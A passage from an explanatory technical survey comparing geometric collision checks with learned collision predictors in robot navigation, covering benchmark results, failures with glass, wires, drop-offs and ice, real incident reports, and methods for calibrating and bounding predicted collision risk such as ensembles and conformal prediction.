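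Their simulated trials also included a geometric planner, which built a height map from LiDAR data and marked obstacles on it. Each table entry gives the number of runs out of 100 that reached the goal, followed by the number that ended in a collision.

| Planner | Course 1, in the training data | Course 2, new | Course 3, new |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ViLiNT** | 79 / 21 | 61 / 39 | 76 / 24 |
| **ViLiNT without its camera** | 72 / 28 | 67 / 33 | 23 / 77 |
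| **NoMaD with further training** | 33 / 67 | 37 / 63 | 12 / 88 |
| **Geometric planner** | 66 / 0 | 89 / 0 | 100 / 0 |

Every failure of the learned policies was a collision. The geometric planner never collided and failed only when it got stuck or found no path. On Course 1, ViLiNT reached more goals than the geometric planner, so it would rank higher on success rate despite colliding in 21 runs.

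The courses also differed in difficulty, so the changes from one column to the next are not purely effects of novelty. But on the new Course 3, ViLiNT without its camera and the geometric planner both relied on LiDAR, and they collided in 77 runs and none. Distance measurements alone don't make a network as dependable as a geometric check. (Switching off the camera was a handicap for ViLiNT, although its training had included examples with the images removed.)

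### Does more varied training data close the gap?

More recordings help mainly if they come from more places. Suomela, Takahata and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments*, used 4,565 hours of driving by small sidewalk robots at 161 locations in 35 countries. Players had steered the robots over the internet as a game. Suomela and colleagues trained policies on different parts of these data and tested them in China, Kenya, Mauritius and Botswana, over 125 km of driving in all. They removed all training data from within 95 km of a test site, except when measuring the value of local data.

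Additional hours from the same locations soon stopped helping, but each doubling of the number of locations reduced failures by about 15%. If the trend continued, halving failures would take roughly 2,900 locations, about 19 times the 153 that the main policy used. Reducing failures to a tenth would take nearly three million.

| Training data | Interventions per 100 m | Average distance to first failure |
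|---|---|---|
| **153 other locations** | 0.86 | 64 m |
| **153 other locations and 25 hours from each test site** | 0.67 | 123 m |
| **25 hours from the test site only** | 1.86 | 39 m |

As in BADGR's trials, the policy with both kinds of data did best and local data alone were not enough. Local data helped less here, probably because the policy had already learned much of what it needed from training in 153 places. When the policy without local data failed, it was usually because the robot left the route, for instance by taking a wrong turn, and not because it collided with something.

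More varied training data can help a robot reach more goals without reducing collisions. *Less Is More* describes a policy, LIMO, that plans a path from a single colour image. Its training data initially consisted of six hours of human driving, and later also included paths that a geometric planner had computed to random goals in the same scenes. At sites not used in training, the share of successful paths rose from 51% to 82%, but the share that hit something stayed at about 14%. The geometric planner's own paths collided in 1% of cases, but the planner had accurate height maps, and the test included only goals it could reach.

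LIMO's measured collision rate is probably higher than its true rate, because the test used a height map to decide what counted as a collision. On an easier set of goals, the same test counted collisions on 11% of the paths that the real robot had walked safely. But some of the remaining failures involved objects that are hard to judge from one image, such as cliff edges, glass doors, nets and piles of snow.

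Practice by trial and error may reduce collisions more than adding recordings of good driving would. In *RVN-Bench*, the NoMaD policy that imitated safe paths had 31 collisions per kilometre in the test homes, compared with 8.7 for the best policy that learned by trial and error from colour images alone. When Lee and colleagues replaced about 6% of NoMaD's training paths with paths that ended in collisions and used a second network to learn from them, the rate fell to 25.8. *From Seeing to Experiencing* (2025) found that more recordings brought only marginal gains beyond a certain point, while practice in simulation raised the success rate by 15% without new recordings.

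### A changed robot or camera

If the robot is made wider, an engineer can update a geometric check by measuring and entering the new footprint, and possibly new limits on speed and braking. If a sensor is moved, it must be recalibrated, because the check depends on the sensor's exact position and direction. A 1-degree error in the assumed direction makes an obstacle 5 m away appear about 9 cm from its true position.

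In a learned system, these facts can be hidden in the training data. Many learned policies output a path in relative units, which software converts to metres using a factor set for each robot. *VISTA* (2026) warns that changing this factor changes the physical path and raises the risk of collision. Suppose a policy plans to go one unit forward and then turn left to avoid a box 1.5 m away. A robot whose unit is 1 m turns in time, but one whose unit is 2 m hits the box before it turns. *VISTA* therefore also gives the network the robot's recent actions, so it can learn how far one unit moves the robot.

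The ViLiNT policy takes the robot's width and length as inputs. In one simulated test, Dezons and colleagues doubled both, and the policy steered around a passage it had previously driven through. However, the policy proposes only forward paths, so if the robot is large enough, none of them will be safe and the robot will get stuck.

A robot's abilities matter as well as its size. *Less Is More* questions whether mixing data from many robots improves a policy, because a four-legged robot that learns from wheeled ones may avoid stairs it could climb. Training a separate network for each robot, as Roth and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

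### Retuning a geometric planner

A geometric planner can also fail in a new place when its settings don't suit the space. In trials by Dezons and colleagues, the planner reached every goal on Course 3 but only 66 of 100 on Course 1, where the obstacles stood closer together. They attribute its failures to a cautious safety distance, which left it stuck or without a path, and say the planner needs extensive tuning for different robots and places.

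A safety distance of 0.3 m works in a warehouse with wide aisles, but it means a round robot with a radius of 0.3 m needs a gap of 1.2 m and can't get through a 0.9 m doorway. Reducing the distance to 0.1 m lets the robot through, but may not leave enough room for error if the new building also has a slippery floor.

Changing this setting takes only minutes, but someone has to notice the problem and choose a better value. The robot stops when the distance is too large, which is easy to notice, but a distance that is too small may go unnoticed until the robot hits something. In the 2026 BARN final, only one of the 12 first attempts succeeded before the teams had adjusted their settings to the course.

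Sharma and colleagues trained a network on human driving to do part of the tuning. It uses the camera images, the robot's motion and the goal to set how heavily the planner weighs collision risk against progress and smooth driving. In three test environments, their system collided in 0% to 7% of runs, compared with 23% to 70% for *MonoMPC*, whose weights an engineer sets by hand. They also replaced the collision predictor, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the automatic tuning.

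## How does each method fail?

Both methods make mistakes, even in a familiar building with well-chosen settings. A sensor may return no reading from a glass wall or a wire. Accurate measurements may not show that the robot could push through an object or would sink into the ground. The map may be out of date, or a network's training data may not have included the kind of object ahead. The robot's software can detect a false alarm more easily than a missed collision, because a false alarm stops the robot from making progress.

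### Glass and mirrors

More than 90% of the light in a laser beam passes through clear glass, so a LiDAR usually measures the wall behind the pane. The glass sends a strong reflection back only where the beam hits it almost at a right angle. A robot driving towards a glass wall may therefore detect only a small patch of glass straight ahead, and the geometric check treats the rest of the pane as free space. A mirror deflects the beam to another object, which then appears in the map at a false position behind the mirror.

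*TOPGN* (Weerakoon, Sathyamoorthy and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a small wheeled robot copes with transparent objects. The robot made ten runs in each of five scenes, which contained glass doors, curved acrylic, mirrors or clear plastic sheets. A run succeeded if the robot reached its goal without hitting anything or getting stuck. All runs used the same planner, based on the dynamic window approach.

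| How the robot detected transparent objects | Successes in all five scenes, out of 50 | Successes in the low-light scene, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| **2D laser scan only** | 2 | 2 |
| **Camera and GDNet, a glass-detection network** | 8 | 0 |
| **Camera and TransLab, another such network** | 10 | 0 |
| **Glass-SLAM, a laser mapping program for glass** | 11 | 4 |
| **TOPGN, which looks for the bright patch in a 3D scan** | 41 | 10 |

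With the laser scan alone, the robot hit a transparent object in every run in three of the scenes. With the camera networks, it more often froze, because they classified free space as glass. For example, TransLab classified an open glass door as closed, so the robot stopped outside the room. Weerakoon and colleagues chose scenes full of transparent objects, so these results don't show how often each method would fail in ordinary buildings.

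In *GlassGuard*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured both missed glass and false obstacles. Their software uses a neural network to find glass in a camera image, looks for the frame in the LiDAR data, and adds a flat barrier to the map. They compared it with two earlier methods on recordings from nine scenes, in which a robot drove 2.1 km past glass walls, doors and balustrades. The map was made of 1 m cubes.

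| Method | Glass mapped at some point | Glass within 2 m that was on the current map | Cubes falsely marked as blocked, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MonoGlass3D** | 61% | 98% | 290 |
| **GlassRecon** | 44% | 83% | 85 |
| **GlassGuard, ordinary camera** | 82% | 84% | 17 |
| **GlassGuard, panoramic camera** | 85% | 89% | 15 |

MonoGlass3D is the safest method by the second column of figures, but that measure also counts glass as mapped if a neighbouring cube is blocked, which was often the case because MonoGlass3D blocked so many cubes. In Guo and colleagues' examples, severe clutter of this kind shortened the planned path or left the robot without one. A small error in a barrier's direction can block free space. If the software turns a 4 m barrier by 10 degrees about one end, the other end moves 0.7 m, most of the width of a 0.9 m doorway. Guo and colleagues evaluated the map but did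 not count collisions, so their figures don't measure how safely the robot drives.

Two delivery robots broke the glass of bus shelters in Chicago on 22 and 24 March 2026. *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* (2026), a news article republished by GRASP Lab, a robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, gives the companies' explanations. Ali Kashani, the head of Serve Robotics, said that three sensors on its robot had failed at the same time, although when one fails, the others usually catch it. Several sensors can miss clean glass for the same reason, so their failures are not independent. If they were, and each of the three missed one pane in 100, all three would miss the same pane only once in a million.

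Coco Robotics said that dull light had made the glass hard for its robot's sensors to detect, and that a remote operator had chosen to steer the robot through the shelter. According to Government Technology, two city agencies confirmed that both robots had struck the glass, but the explanations come from the companies. Neither company said whether its software used a geometric check, a learned predictor or both, so the crashes are not evidence against either method in particular.

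Serve has since made its robots slow down near bus shelters, which works even when the sensors miss the glass. An ultrasonic sensor is another remedy, because glass reflects sound.

### Thin objects, drops and overhangs

Suppose a LiDAR with beams a quarter of a degree apart scans a vertical cable 5 mm thick. At 5 m the beams are 22 mm apart, so one hits the cable in only about 23% of sweeps. With the values that Hornung and colleagues give to hits and misses, a cell needs a hit in about a third of sweeps to become occupied. The check would therefore treat the cable's position as free until the robot was about 3.5 m away, if beam width is ignored. That is enough distance for a wheeled robot at 2 m/s to stop, but not for a drone at 10 m/s.

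A horizontal chain is harder to detect, because a flat scan 20 cm above the floor passes under a chain at 50 cm. A learned predictor may also miss the chain if its camera images lack detail. The cameras that Kahn and colleagues used spread 640 pixels across 170 degrees, so at 5 m each pixel covers about 23 mm, and a 5 mm cable fills only about a fifth of a pixel's width.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) describes a software recall of 1,212 driverless cars after some hit chains, gates and similar barriers. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had asked about seven such collisions, and Waymo told it of nine more. Nobody was hurt. Waymo attributes the collisions to how its software detected the barriers or responded to them, but left the form's field for the cause blank. The report therefore establishes a recurring problem with this kind of obstacle, but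 not whether detection or response failed. Waymo states that new software made such collisions much less likely, but gives no rate.

On 18 November 2025, a delivery drone in Waco, Texas, clipped an internet cable as it climbed away from a customer's garden, then landed safely, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) decided not to investigate, but the Federal Aviation Administration opened an inquiry. The article does not report whether the drone's sensors had detected the cable.

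Drop-offs are dangerous because the sensor finds nothing where the floor should be. A flat scan does not measure the floor, so the top of a staircase appears as free space. A depth camera can show the drop as a gap in the data. If the camera is 0.5 m above the floor and the edge of a 20 cm step is 2 m away, the edge hides the first 0.8 m of the lower floor. Software that treats unseen space as blocked will stop the robot there, but it will also stop for harmless gaps, such as one left by a shiny floor tile. Treating unseen space as free may send the robot over the edge. A learned predictor could recognise the stair edge or the handrail, but it would have few real falls to learn from because designers rarely let robots fall downstairs to collect data.

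A robot that extends above its scanner's plane can hit overhangs that the scanner doesn't detect. A scanner 20 cm above the floor detects the legs of a table but not the top, so a robot 1 m tall may try to drive between the legs. A 3D sensor detects the table top, but an ordinary height map stores only one height per cell. Storing the highest point marks the space under tables and door lintels as blocked, even for a robot low enough to fit, while storing the lowest point leaves the table top out of the map.

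### Dust, darkness and blank surfaces

A LiDAR supplies its own light, so it works in the dark, but dust and fog can reflect its beams and put false obstacles on the map. An ordinary camera loses detail in the dark and contrast in fog, so an obstacle may blend into the background. The robot can compensate by slowing down, but only if its software registers how little the sensors can detect.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one fatal, involving Tesla's driver-assistance system, which relies only on cameras and requires driver supervision. NHTSA found that, in the crashes it had reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or failed to warn the driver, until immediately before the crash. Tesla's analysis suggested that an updated detection system might have made a difference in three of the nine.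 The investigation is preliminary and NHTSA has since extended it, so the findings raise a concern about the warning system but don't establish the full cause of each crash.

Dust can also affect the sensors that measure a drone's altitude. Amazon suspended its drone deliveries in January 2025 after finding this problem in the Arizona desert. A month earlier, two of its drones had crashed during tests because of wrong altitude readings. A news report blamed rain, but the NTSB found that no rain had fallen in the area that day, according to FLYING.

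Cameras that measure distance or motion by matching details between images work poorly on blank surfaces. A plain white wall has few details to match, so a stereo depth camera may leave a hole in its depth image. If the software treats the hole as free space, the robot may drive into the wall.

A lack of visual detail can also make the estimate of a robot's own motion inaccurate, as probably happened to NASA's Mars helicopter Ingenuity in January 2024. NASA JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) explains that Ingenuity measured its speed by tracking pebbles and other details on the ground. Flight data show that about 20 seconds into its last flight, over smooth sand, the software could no longer find enough of them. The investigators consider the most likely of several explanations to be that the helicopter therefore landed with too much sideways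 speed, which broke its rotor blades. Photographs also suggest that it landed with too much sideways speed.

### Grass, curtains, mud and ice

A geometric check mistakes tall grass and curtains for obstacles because it measures their shape and not how easily they give way, as happened in BADGR's off-road trials. A learned predictor trained on drives through grass can avoid this mistake but can miss a real obstacle, because grass that hides a tree stump may look just like grass the robot has driven through safely.

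Mud, ice and deep snow cause missed failures instead, since they can look flat and open on a map. Ice also lengthens the stopping distance. The robot in the earlier example, which stopped from 2 m/s in 1.73 m, would need 4.4 m if ice reduced its braking from 1.5 to 0.5 m/s², so it could hit an obstacle even if the map showed it in the right place. Software can detect wheel slip by comparing wheel speed with measured motion, but only once the robot is on the ice.

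A learned predictor also has difficulty with a surface missing from its training data. Even Roth and colleagues' network, which uses readings from the robot's body, can respond to slipping only after the robot's first steps on ice.

Even when a robot detects a dangerous surface, its planner may respond too weakly. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes road vehicles that might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that they might not be able to cross. NHTSA records that, as an interim measure, Waymo updated its maps and placed tighter weather limits on where and when the cars could drive.

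### Old maps and wrong positions

A geometric check can fail even if every reading was correct when the sensor took it. Suppose the robot's position estimate drifts by 1% of the distance driven, and the robot returns to a doorway after 20 m. The door frame may be 20 cm from its place on the map, twice the 10 cm safety distance in the earlier example. The check raises a false alarm on one side of the doorway and may miss a collision on the other. New scans can reveal the error if the frame is in view, but not if the robot is reversing without a rear sensor.

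Timing errors have a similar effect. Lee and Kim (2026) warn in *FORTE* that stationary structures can appear to move if software combines scans without correcting for the robot's motion. If a robot turns at 1 radian per second and scans ten times a second, a wall 3 m away shifts by 30 cm between uncorrected scans. The wall would appear to be moving at 3 m/s, about twice walking speed, to software that predicts movement.

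When a person walks away, the map cells they occupied stay blocked until enough new readings clear them. If the sensor no longer covers the area, the false obstacle can remain indefinitely. Clearing the whole map removes it, but also removes real obstacles that are out of view. Weerakoon and colleagues found that mapping programs that keep weak reflections to detect glass also recorded a trail of obstacles behind moving people. Settings that prevented the trails made the programs worse at detecting glass.

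A planner that predicts where people will be but ignores when can also block free space. Many planners combine all the predicted positions into one fixed map, so a person crossing the corridor blocks a whole strip of it. Lee and Kim instead predict ten grids, one for each tenth of the next second, and compare each point on a path with the grid for the moment the robot would arrive. A robot at 1 m/s reaches a point 0.8 m ahead after 0.8 seconds, so the planner checks that point against the eighth grid. If that grid shows the person has left the point, the path counts as free there.

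A learned predictor that uses only the current image avoids these map errors, but it has no record of obstacles outside the camera's view. Processing delays also affect it as much as they affect a geometric check.

Two Amazon delivery drones struck the same crane near Tolleson, Arizona, on 1 October 2025, after a scan of the area had gone out of date. NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025) reproduces the official factual report. Amazon's ground crew scanned the surroundings from a rooftop at about 06:58 and found no new obstructions. A construction crew raised the crane between 07:30 and 08:00, and the next scan was due at about midday. The first drone hit the crane at 09:49 and the second about nine minutes later.

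The report establishes that the morning scan could not have included the raised crane. It does not explain why the drones' own sensors failed to prevent the collisions, whether those sensors were meant to detect obstacles at cruising height, or why the second drone flew into an obstacle the first had already hit.

### What a network learns from its examples

Rare collisions may have almost no effect on a network's training. If one crash in a thousand involved a glass door, about 12 of the 11,500 crashes of Gandhi and colleagues' drone would involve one. A network could get all 12 wrong and still predict 99.9% of the crashes correctly, and its output would not show that it had never learned about glass doors.

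Networks can also depend on features that merely coincide with danger or safety in the training data. If every free path in the recordings crosses grey carpet, the network may learn to classify grey carpet as safe, even where it ends at a staircase. The camera networks in TOPGN's trials made a similar error, often marking free space as glass where the image contained bright lamps or reflections from shiny surfaces. Blur from the robot's movement also caused errors.

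Newer networks make fewer such errors but have not eliminated them. GlassGuard's network missed about 17% of the glass in one standard set of photographs and 8% in another. In the first set, about 11% of what it marked as glass was something else.

Moving the camera can change every prediction. Suppose a network has learned to judge distance from how far below the horizon an object meets the floor. With the camera 30 cm above the floor, an obstacle 2 m away meets the floor 8.5 degrees below the horizon. If a knock tilts the camera 3 degrees down, the obstacle moves up in the image and appears to be 3.1 m away, so the robot may brake too late. If the camera tilts 3 degrees up instead, the obstacle appears to be only 1.5 m away, which can cause a false alarm. Tilting a depth camera also causes errors in a geometric check, but software can detect the tilt because a level floor appears to slope.

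A predictor trained on data without moving people may treat a pedestrian as stationary. A single image does not show how fast someone is walking, and a person walking at 1.4 m/s covers 2.8 m in two seconds. The predictor may therefore give a low collision probability to a path that the person is about to cross. A basic geometric check makes the same mistake.

People can also mislead either method deliberately, by showing altered images to a camera or sending false signals to a range sensor.

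### The main failures compared

The table covers a basic geometric check and a learned predictor that uses an ordinary camera. Some entries may not hold with other sensors or training data.

| Cause | Geometric check | Learned predictor | How it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Glass** | Missed collision | Either error, depending on light, dirt and training | Often only on impact |
| **Thin wires and chains** | Missed collision, or late detection | Missed collision if the image lacks detail | Sudden braking or impact |
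| **Drop-offs** | Missed fall if unseen space counts as free, otherwise false alarms | Missed fall if training lacked examples | Robot falls, or stops at harmless gaps |
| **Overhangs** | Missed collision above a flat scan | Depends on the camera's view and the training labels | Upper part of the robot hits something |
| **Dust and fog** | False alarms from particles, shorter range | Missed collision as contrast falls | Noisy readings or a blurred image |
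| **Darkness** | Little effect with LiDAR | Either error | Software can measure low brightness |
| **Blank walls** | Missed collision if gaps in stereo depth count as free | Depends on training | Holes in the depth image |
| **Grass and curtains** | False alarm | Often correct if training included them | Robot stops or takes a detour |
| **Mud, ice and deep snow** | Missed failure | Missed failure if the surface is new | Wheel slip, usually too late |
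| **Position drift** | Either error | Little effect without a map | New scans do not fit the map |
| **Person has left** | False alarm until the cells clear | Little effect without a memory | Robot avoids empty space |
| **Rare object** | Little effect if the sensor measures it | Either error | Often no warning |
| **Moved camera** | Either error if the check uses a depth camera | Either error | Floor appears to slope in depth data |
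| **Moving people** | Missed collision if the check ignores motion | Missed collision if training lacked them | Late braking or impact |

### Are geometric failures more predictable?

Engineers often prefer geometric methods because they expect them to fail predictably and networks to fail unpredictably. There is good evidence that geometric methods do fail predictably. An engineer who knows how a laser works can list glass, thin wires and drop-offs as dangers before the robot moves. In TOPGN's trials, the planner that used only a laser scan failed in 48 of 50 runs, as its sensor's limits would suggest.

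Whether a LiDAR detects a pane of glass depends partly on how dirty the glass is, so it is hard to predict which pane a robot will hit. In one of TOPGN's scenes, dust on the glass reflected enough light for the LiDAR to detect it. Vijay Kumar, an engineer at the University of Pennsylvania, told a reporter in Chicago that dirt and snow make bus shelters easier to detect in winter, while rain can wash the glass clear again. A robot that stops at a dirty shelter may therefore drive into the same shelter after rain.

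In large geometric systems, several faults together can also do much more harm than tests of each fault alone would suggest. Guo and colleagues tested the effect of removing three of GlassGuard's map-correction steps. Removing them one at a time changed the number of falsely blocked cubes by +74%, +33% and −4%, a total of about 103%. Removing all three together raised the number by 352%, because each step had been correcting errors that the others let through.

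Some failures of networks are easy to predict once someone has tested for them. Low light, strong reflections and unfamiliar places are obvious conditions to test, and a network can fail in them consistently, as BADGR did in a new area before it had local training data. But engineers lack a complete list of the features a network depends on, so they cannot be sure that they have tested every condition that matters.

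Engineers can usually find the cause of a geometric failure more easily than that of a learned one. If the robot recorded its sensor data and map, an engineer can check whether the map marked the obstacle's cell as free, whether it put the obstacle in the wrong place, or whether the planner failed to account for it. With a learned predictor, the engineer can run the network again on the same image and confirm that it returned a low collision probability, but the recording does not show why. Changing the lighting or covering parts of the image can narrow down the cause. Adding similar examples to the training data may correct the error, but retraining can also change predictions elsewhere, so the engineer has to repeat the earlier tests.

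## Can the predicted probability be trusted?

A planner that only compares candidate motions needs a network that ranks them correctly. The predicted probabilities themselves matter once a designer sets an absolute limit, such as stopping if every path has a risk above 5%, or weighs risk against progress, as BADGR does. The network then has to be calibrated, meaning that about one in ten motions with a predicted risk of 10% ends in a collision.

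To measure calibration, an engineer runs the network on recorded motions that were not in its training data, groups the motions by predicted probability, and compares the average prediction in each group with the share that collided. The table shows this comparison for 1,000 invented motions.

| Predicted probability | Motions | Average prediction | Share that collided | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
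| **0–20%** | 700 | 5% | 7% | 2 points |
| **20–50%** | 150 | 35% | 30% | 5 points |
| **50–80%** | 50 | 65% | 50% | 15 points |
| **80–100%** | 100 | 95% | 80% | 15 points |

The expected calibration error, which is the average gap weighted by the number of motions in each group, is 4.4 percentage points. This average can mislead a robot's designer, because a planner chooses nearly all its motions from the first row. The gap there is only 2 points, but the true risk is 40% higher than the prediction. That row also mixes predictions of 0.1% with predictions of 15%, and checking the smallest ones separately requires thousands of motions.

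A network can be well calibrated without being useful. About 20% of the motions in the table ended in a collision, so a network that predicted that rate for every motion would be perfectly calibrated, but it would give the same probability to driving through a doorway as to driving into a wall.

### Training on more collisions than the robot will meet

Training ORACLE, the drone predictor, with extra weight on collisions pushes its predicted probabilities above the true risks. If each collision counts three times, a network with a threshold of 50% flags every motion whose true risk is above 25%. Flagging more borderline motions raises recall but lowers precision. Lowering the threshold to 25% on an unweighted network would have much the same effect without distorting the probabilities.

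An engineer who knows the weight w can recover the true risk q from the output p:

q = p / (p + w(1 − p))

With w = 3, an output of 25% means a true risk of 10%.

The mix of training examples has a similar effect. Nguyen and colleagues added artificial examples until about half their data contained a collision. Suppose that in flight only 1% of candidates would collide. Collisions then have odds of 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1, so an output of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, corresponds to odds of 9 to 99, a risk of about 8%. (This assumes that collisions and safe motions each look the same in flight as they did in training.)

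Nguyen and colleagues report ORACLE's precision and recall but not its calibration. The 98.3% precision also depends on the data having equal numbers of dangerous and safe motions. With that balance and a recall of 97.4%, it implies that the network flags about 1.7% of safe motions. The table applies the recall and this 1.7% rate to 10,000 candidate motions in three places.

| Candidates that would collide | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision | Missed collisions among passed candidates |
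|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 4,870 | 130 | 85 | 98% | 1 in 39 |
| **10%** | 974 | 26 | 153 | 86% | 1 in 340 |
| **1%** | 97 | 3 | 168 | 37% | 1 in 3,700 |

With the same network, nearly two out of three alarms in the last row are false. A candidate that passes the check is also much safer there than in the first row, simply because so few candidates are dangerous.

The 37% precision in the last row is a rough figure. ORACLE's reported accuracy of 98.15% is consistent with data that has slightly fewer collisions than safe motions. In that case, the false-alarm rate would fall to about 1.3% and the precision would rise to about 43%. The false-alarm rate may be lower still in an open hall, where most safe paths are far from any obstacle and easy to classify.

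An engineer can correct a trained network's predicted collision probabilities by fitting a curve that converts them into the collision frequencies observed in test motions. The correction is valid only for places with a similar mix of motions, so a robot that leaves a cluttered storeroom for an empty corridor may need a different curve.

### The planner picks out underestimates

A network whose predictions are right on average over all candidate arcs can still underestimate the risk of the one the planner chooses. Suppose ten arcs each have a true risk of 10%, and the network's independent estimates scatter around that value with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The lowest of the ten estimates will average about 5.4%, so a planner that picks the arc with the lowest estimate will, on average, underestimate its risk by about half. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse,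 and it gets worse with more candidates.

The same effect makes missed collisions more dangerous than a high recall suggests. Suppose 30 of ORACLE's 64 candidates lead into obstacles and the network misses each with a probability of 2.6%, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them looks safe is

1 − 0.974³⁰ ≈ 55%

Among the candidates with low predicted collision cost, ORACLE flies the one closest to the goal direction. If the goal lies behind a wall and the network fails to predict the collision for a candidate that leads straight into the wall, ORACLE will choose that candidate over safe ones on either side.

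It is unrealistic to treat the misses as independent, because all 30 predictions come from the same image and neighbouring arcs cross almost the same space. Suppose instead that the arcs form three groups of ten, and that the network misses the collisions on either all the arcs in a group or none of them. The chance of a miss in any one decision falls to about 8%, but each miss makes ten adjacent arcs look safe. Adding the risk of neighbouring paths, as Roth and colleagues do, would not reveal the error, and neither would deciding again 50 milliseconds later, because the next image is nearly identical. Assuming independence therefore exaggerates both how often a decision goes wrong and how easily the next decision corrects it.

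### Repeated passes and ensembles

One remedy is ORACLE's allowance for uncertainty, which penalises a candidate if its 25 evaluations disagree. The five versions of the network come from switching off parts at random, a technique called dropout. For version n, let mₙ be the mean collision cost over the five values for the drone's motion and sₙ² the variance. If m is the mean over all versions, then

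total variance = average of [sₙ² + (mₙ − m)²]

cautious cost = m + k × √(total variance)

where the designer chooses k. Suppose the five versions give an arc mean costs of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and the different speeds add a variance of 0.01. The mean is 0.30 and the total variance is 0.03, so with k = 1 the cautious cost is 0.47. Another arc, with a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of only 0.05, has a cautious cost of 0.45, so it now ranks as safer. This partly offsets the optimiser's curse, because estimates that vary widely are the most likely to be low by luck.

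The allowance halved the number of flights with a collision in the simulated test described earlier. But the planner without it lacked both dropout and the speed variations, so the test can't separate their effects. The speed variations work only if the drone's estimate of its own speed error is realistic. If the estimated error is 0.1 m/s and the real error is 1 m/s, all five values will be far off. The cautious cost is also not a probability, so it provides no absolute limit.

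An ensemble uses several separately trained networks. *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* combines dropout with bootstrapping, which trains each network on its own dataset, drawn at random with repeats from the original examples. Each dataset contains about 63% of those examples, so a rare crash influences some networks and not others, and their predictions for similar situations tend to differ.

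Disagreement among the networks in an ensemble is a useful warning, but agreement is weak evidence of safety. If no training recording contains a glass door, every network may classify one as open space. Lütjens, Everett and How (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, used dropout and bootstrapping to make a robot more careful around pedestrians, because networks tend to be overconfident on inputs unlike their training data. A robot most needs accurate uncertainty estimates when its input is very unfamiliar, but Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, doubt that either technique provides them in that case.

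A single network can also predict its own margin of error, as in the camera systems that predict a path's clearance as a bell curve. *MonoMPC* explains why the width of that curve is hard to learn. Each training path has a measured clearance to compare with the predicted mean, but no measured width, so the network may make the curve far too wide or too narrow. In 60 real runs with each version, the robot collided in 28.3% of runs when the network learned the width in the standard way. The rate fell to 6.6% when training also penalised widths that made safe paths look risky or unsafe paths look safe. The rate was 41.5% when the curve had almost no width.

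These results show that the width matters for driving, but not that it is calibrated, because the extra penalty favors any width that correctly sorts the training paths into safe and unsafe.

### Recognising unfamiliar input

Richter and Roy instead check whether the image resembles the training data before using the prediction. They train an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the image from that list. It reconstructs familiar kinds of images well and unfamiliar ones badly. When the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold, the robot ignores its collision predictor and switches to a cautious driving method. In familiar kinds of places, the robot drove 50% faster than with the cautious method alone. In new places, it could safely collect training data so that those places would later count as familiar.

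Richter and Roy write that a robot that switches to a cautious method when a detector flags an unfamiliar image can work anywhere, without concern for whether it has had the right training. That is true only if the detector flags every unfamiliar image that would mislead the predictor, and if the cautious method is safe there. A familiar-looking image can also mislead the predictor, since a very clean glass door looks much like an open doorway. A new poster on a wall can trigger the cautious method even though it doesn't affect the robot's path.

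Later detectors use more than a colour image. *Safe Robot Navigation via Multi-Modal Anomaly Detection* found that combining colour, depth and the direction surfaces face worked best, with an AUROC above 0.95. Even with an AUROC of 0.95, a typical detector that catches 85% of unfamiliar images also flags about 10% of familiar ones, which is about two false warnings a second at 20 images a second. The software could wait for several warnings in a row before slowing down, but the robot would travel further in the meantime.

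### What conformal prediction guarantees

In conformal prediction, an engineer measures the network's errors on a set of test cases and adds a margin large enough to cover most of them, rather than relying on the network's own estimate of its errors. Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) applied this to ready-made obstacle-detection networks in *Perceive With Confidence*, and Mei, Dixit and colleagues (2025) extended the work under the same title.

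The experiment used 400 simulated rooms, each 8 m square with one to five chairs. In each room, the network drew boxes around the chairs it detected from 400 sampled robot positions. A program then found the smallest enlargement that made the boxes cover every visible part of every chair from all those positions. For a guarantee of 85%, the basic method sorts the 400 enlargements and takes the 341st smallest, because 0.85 × 401 is 340.85, which rounds up to 341. If a new room comes from the same source as the others, its required enlargement is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the order. The chance that it is no larger than the 341st is therefore at least 341 in 401, or just over 85%.

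This argument works for any network, however bad, because a worse network gets a larger margin. But a 99.9% guarantee requires at least 999 rooms, and with fewer the method returns an infinite margin. The basic guarantee is an average over all the sets of 400 rooms that someone might have drawn. Mei and colleagues therefore use a slightly stricter rank, so that the 85% guarantee holds with 99% confidence for the one set they have.

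The resulting margin was 0.75 m on every side of a box, enough to block most doorways. The robot regains some of this space as it moves, because the software keeps only the overlap between a chair's enlarged boxes from different positions, and this overlap shrinks with each new view. If the guarantee holds in a room, the enlarged boxes from every sampled position contain the chair, so their overlap does too.

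Mei and colleagues also tested a margin of only 0.05 m, based on the average error over rooms and positions instead of the error at the worst position in each room. In simulation, the share of runs in which the software marked part of an obstacle as free exceeded the permitted rate at every level they tried. With the worst-case margin, the share stayed within the limit each time. A run includes many positions that depend on the planner's choice of path, so an average over positions chosen in advance doesn't bound the errors the robot will encounter.

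They then tested both margins on a real four-legged robot, at an average speed of 0.4 m/s and later at 1.5 m/s.

| Margin around each box | Runs with a collision at 0.4 m/s | Runs with a collision at 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| **Worst position in each room** | 3 of 30 | 3 of 15 |
| **Average over positions** | 15 of 30 | 10 of 15 |

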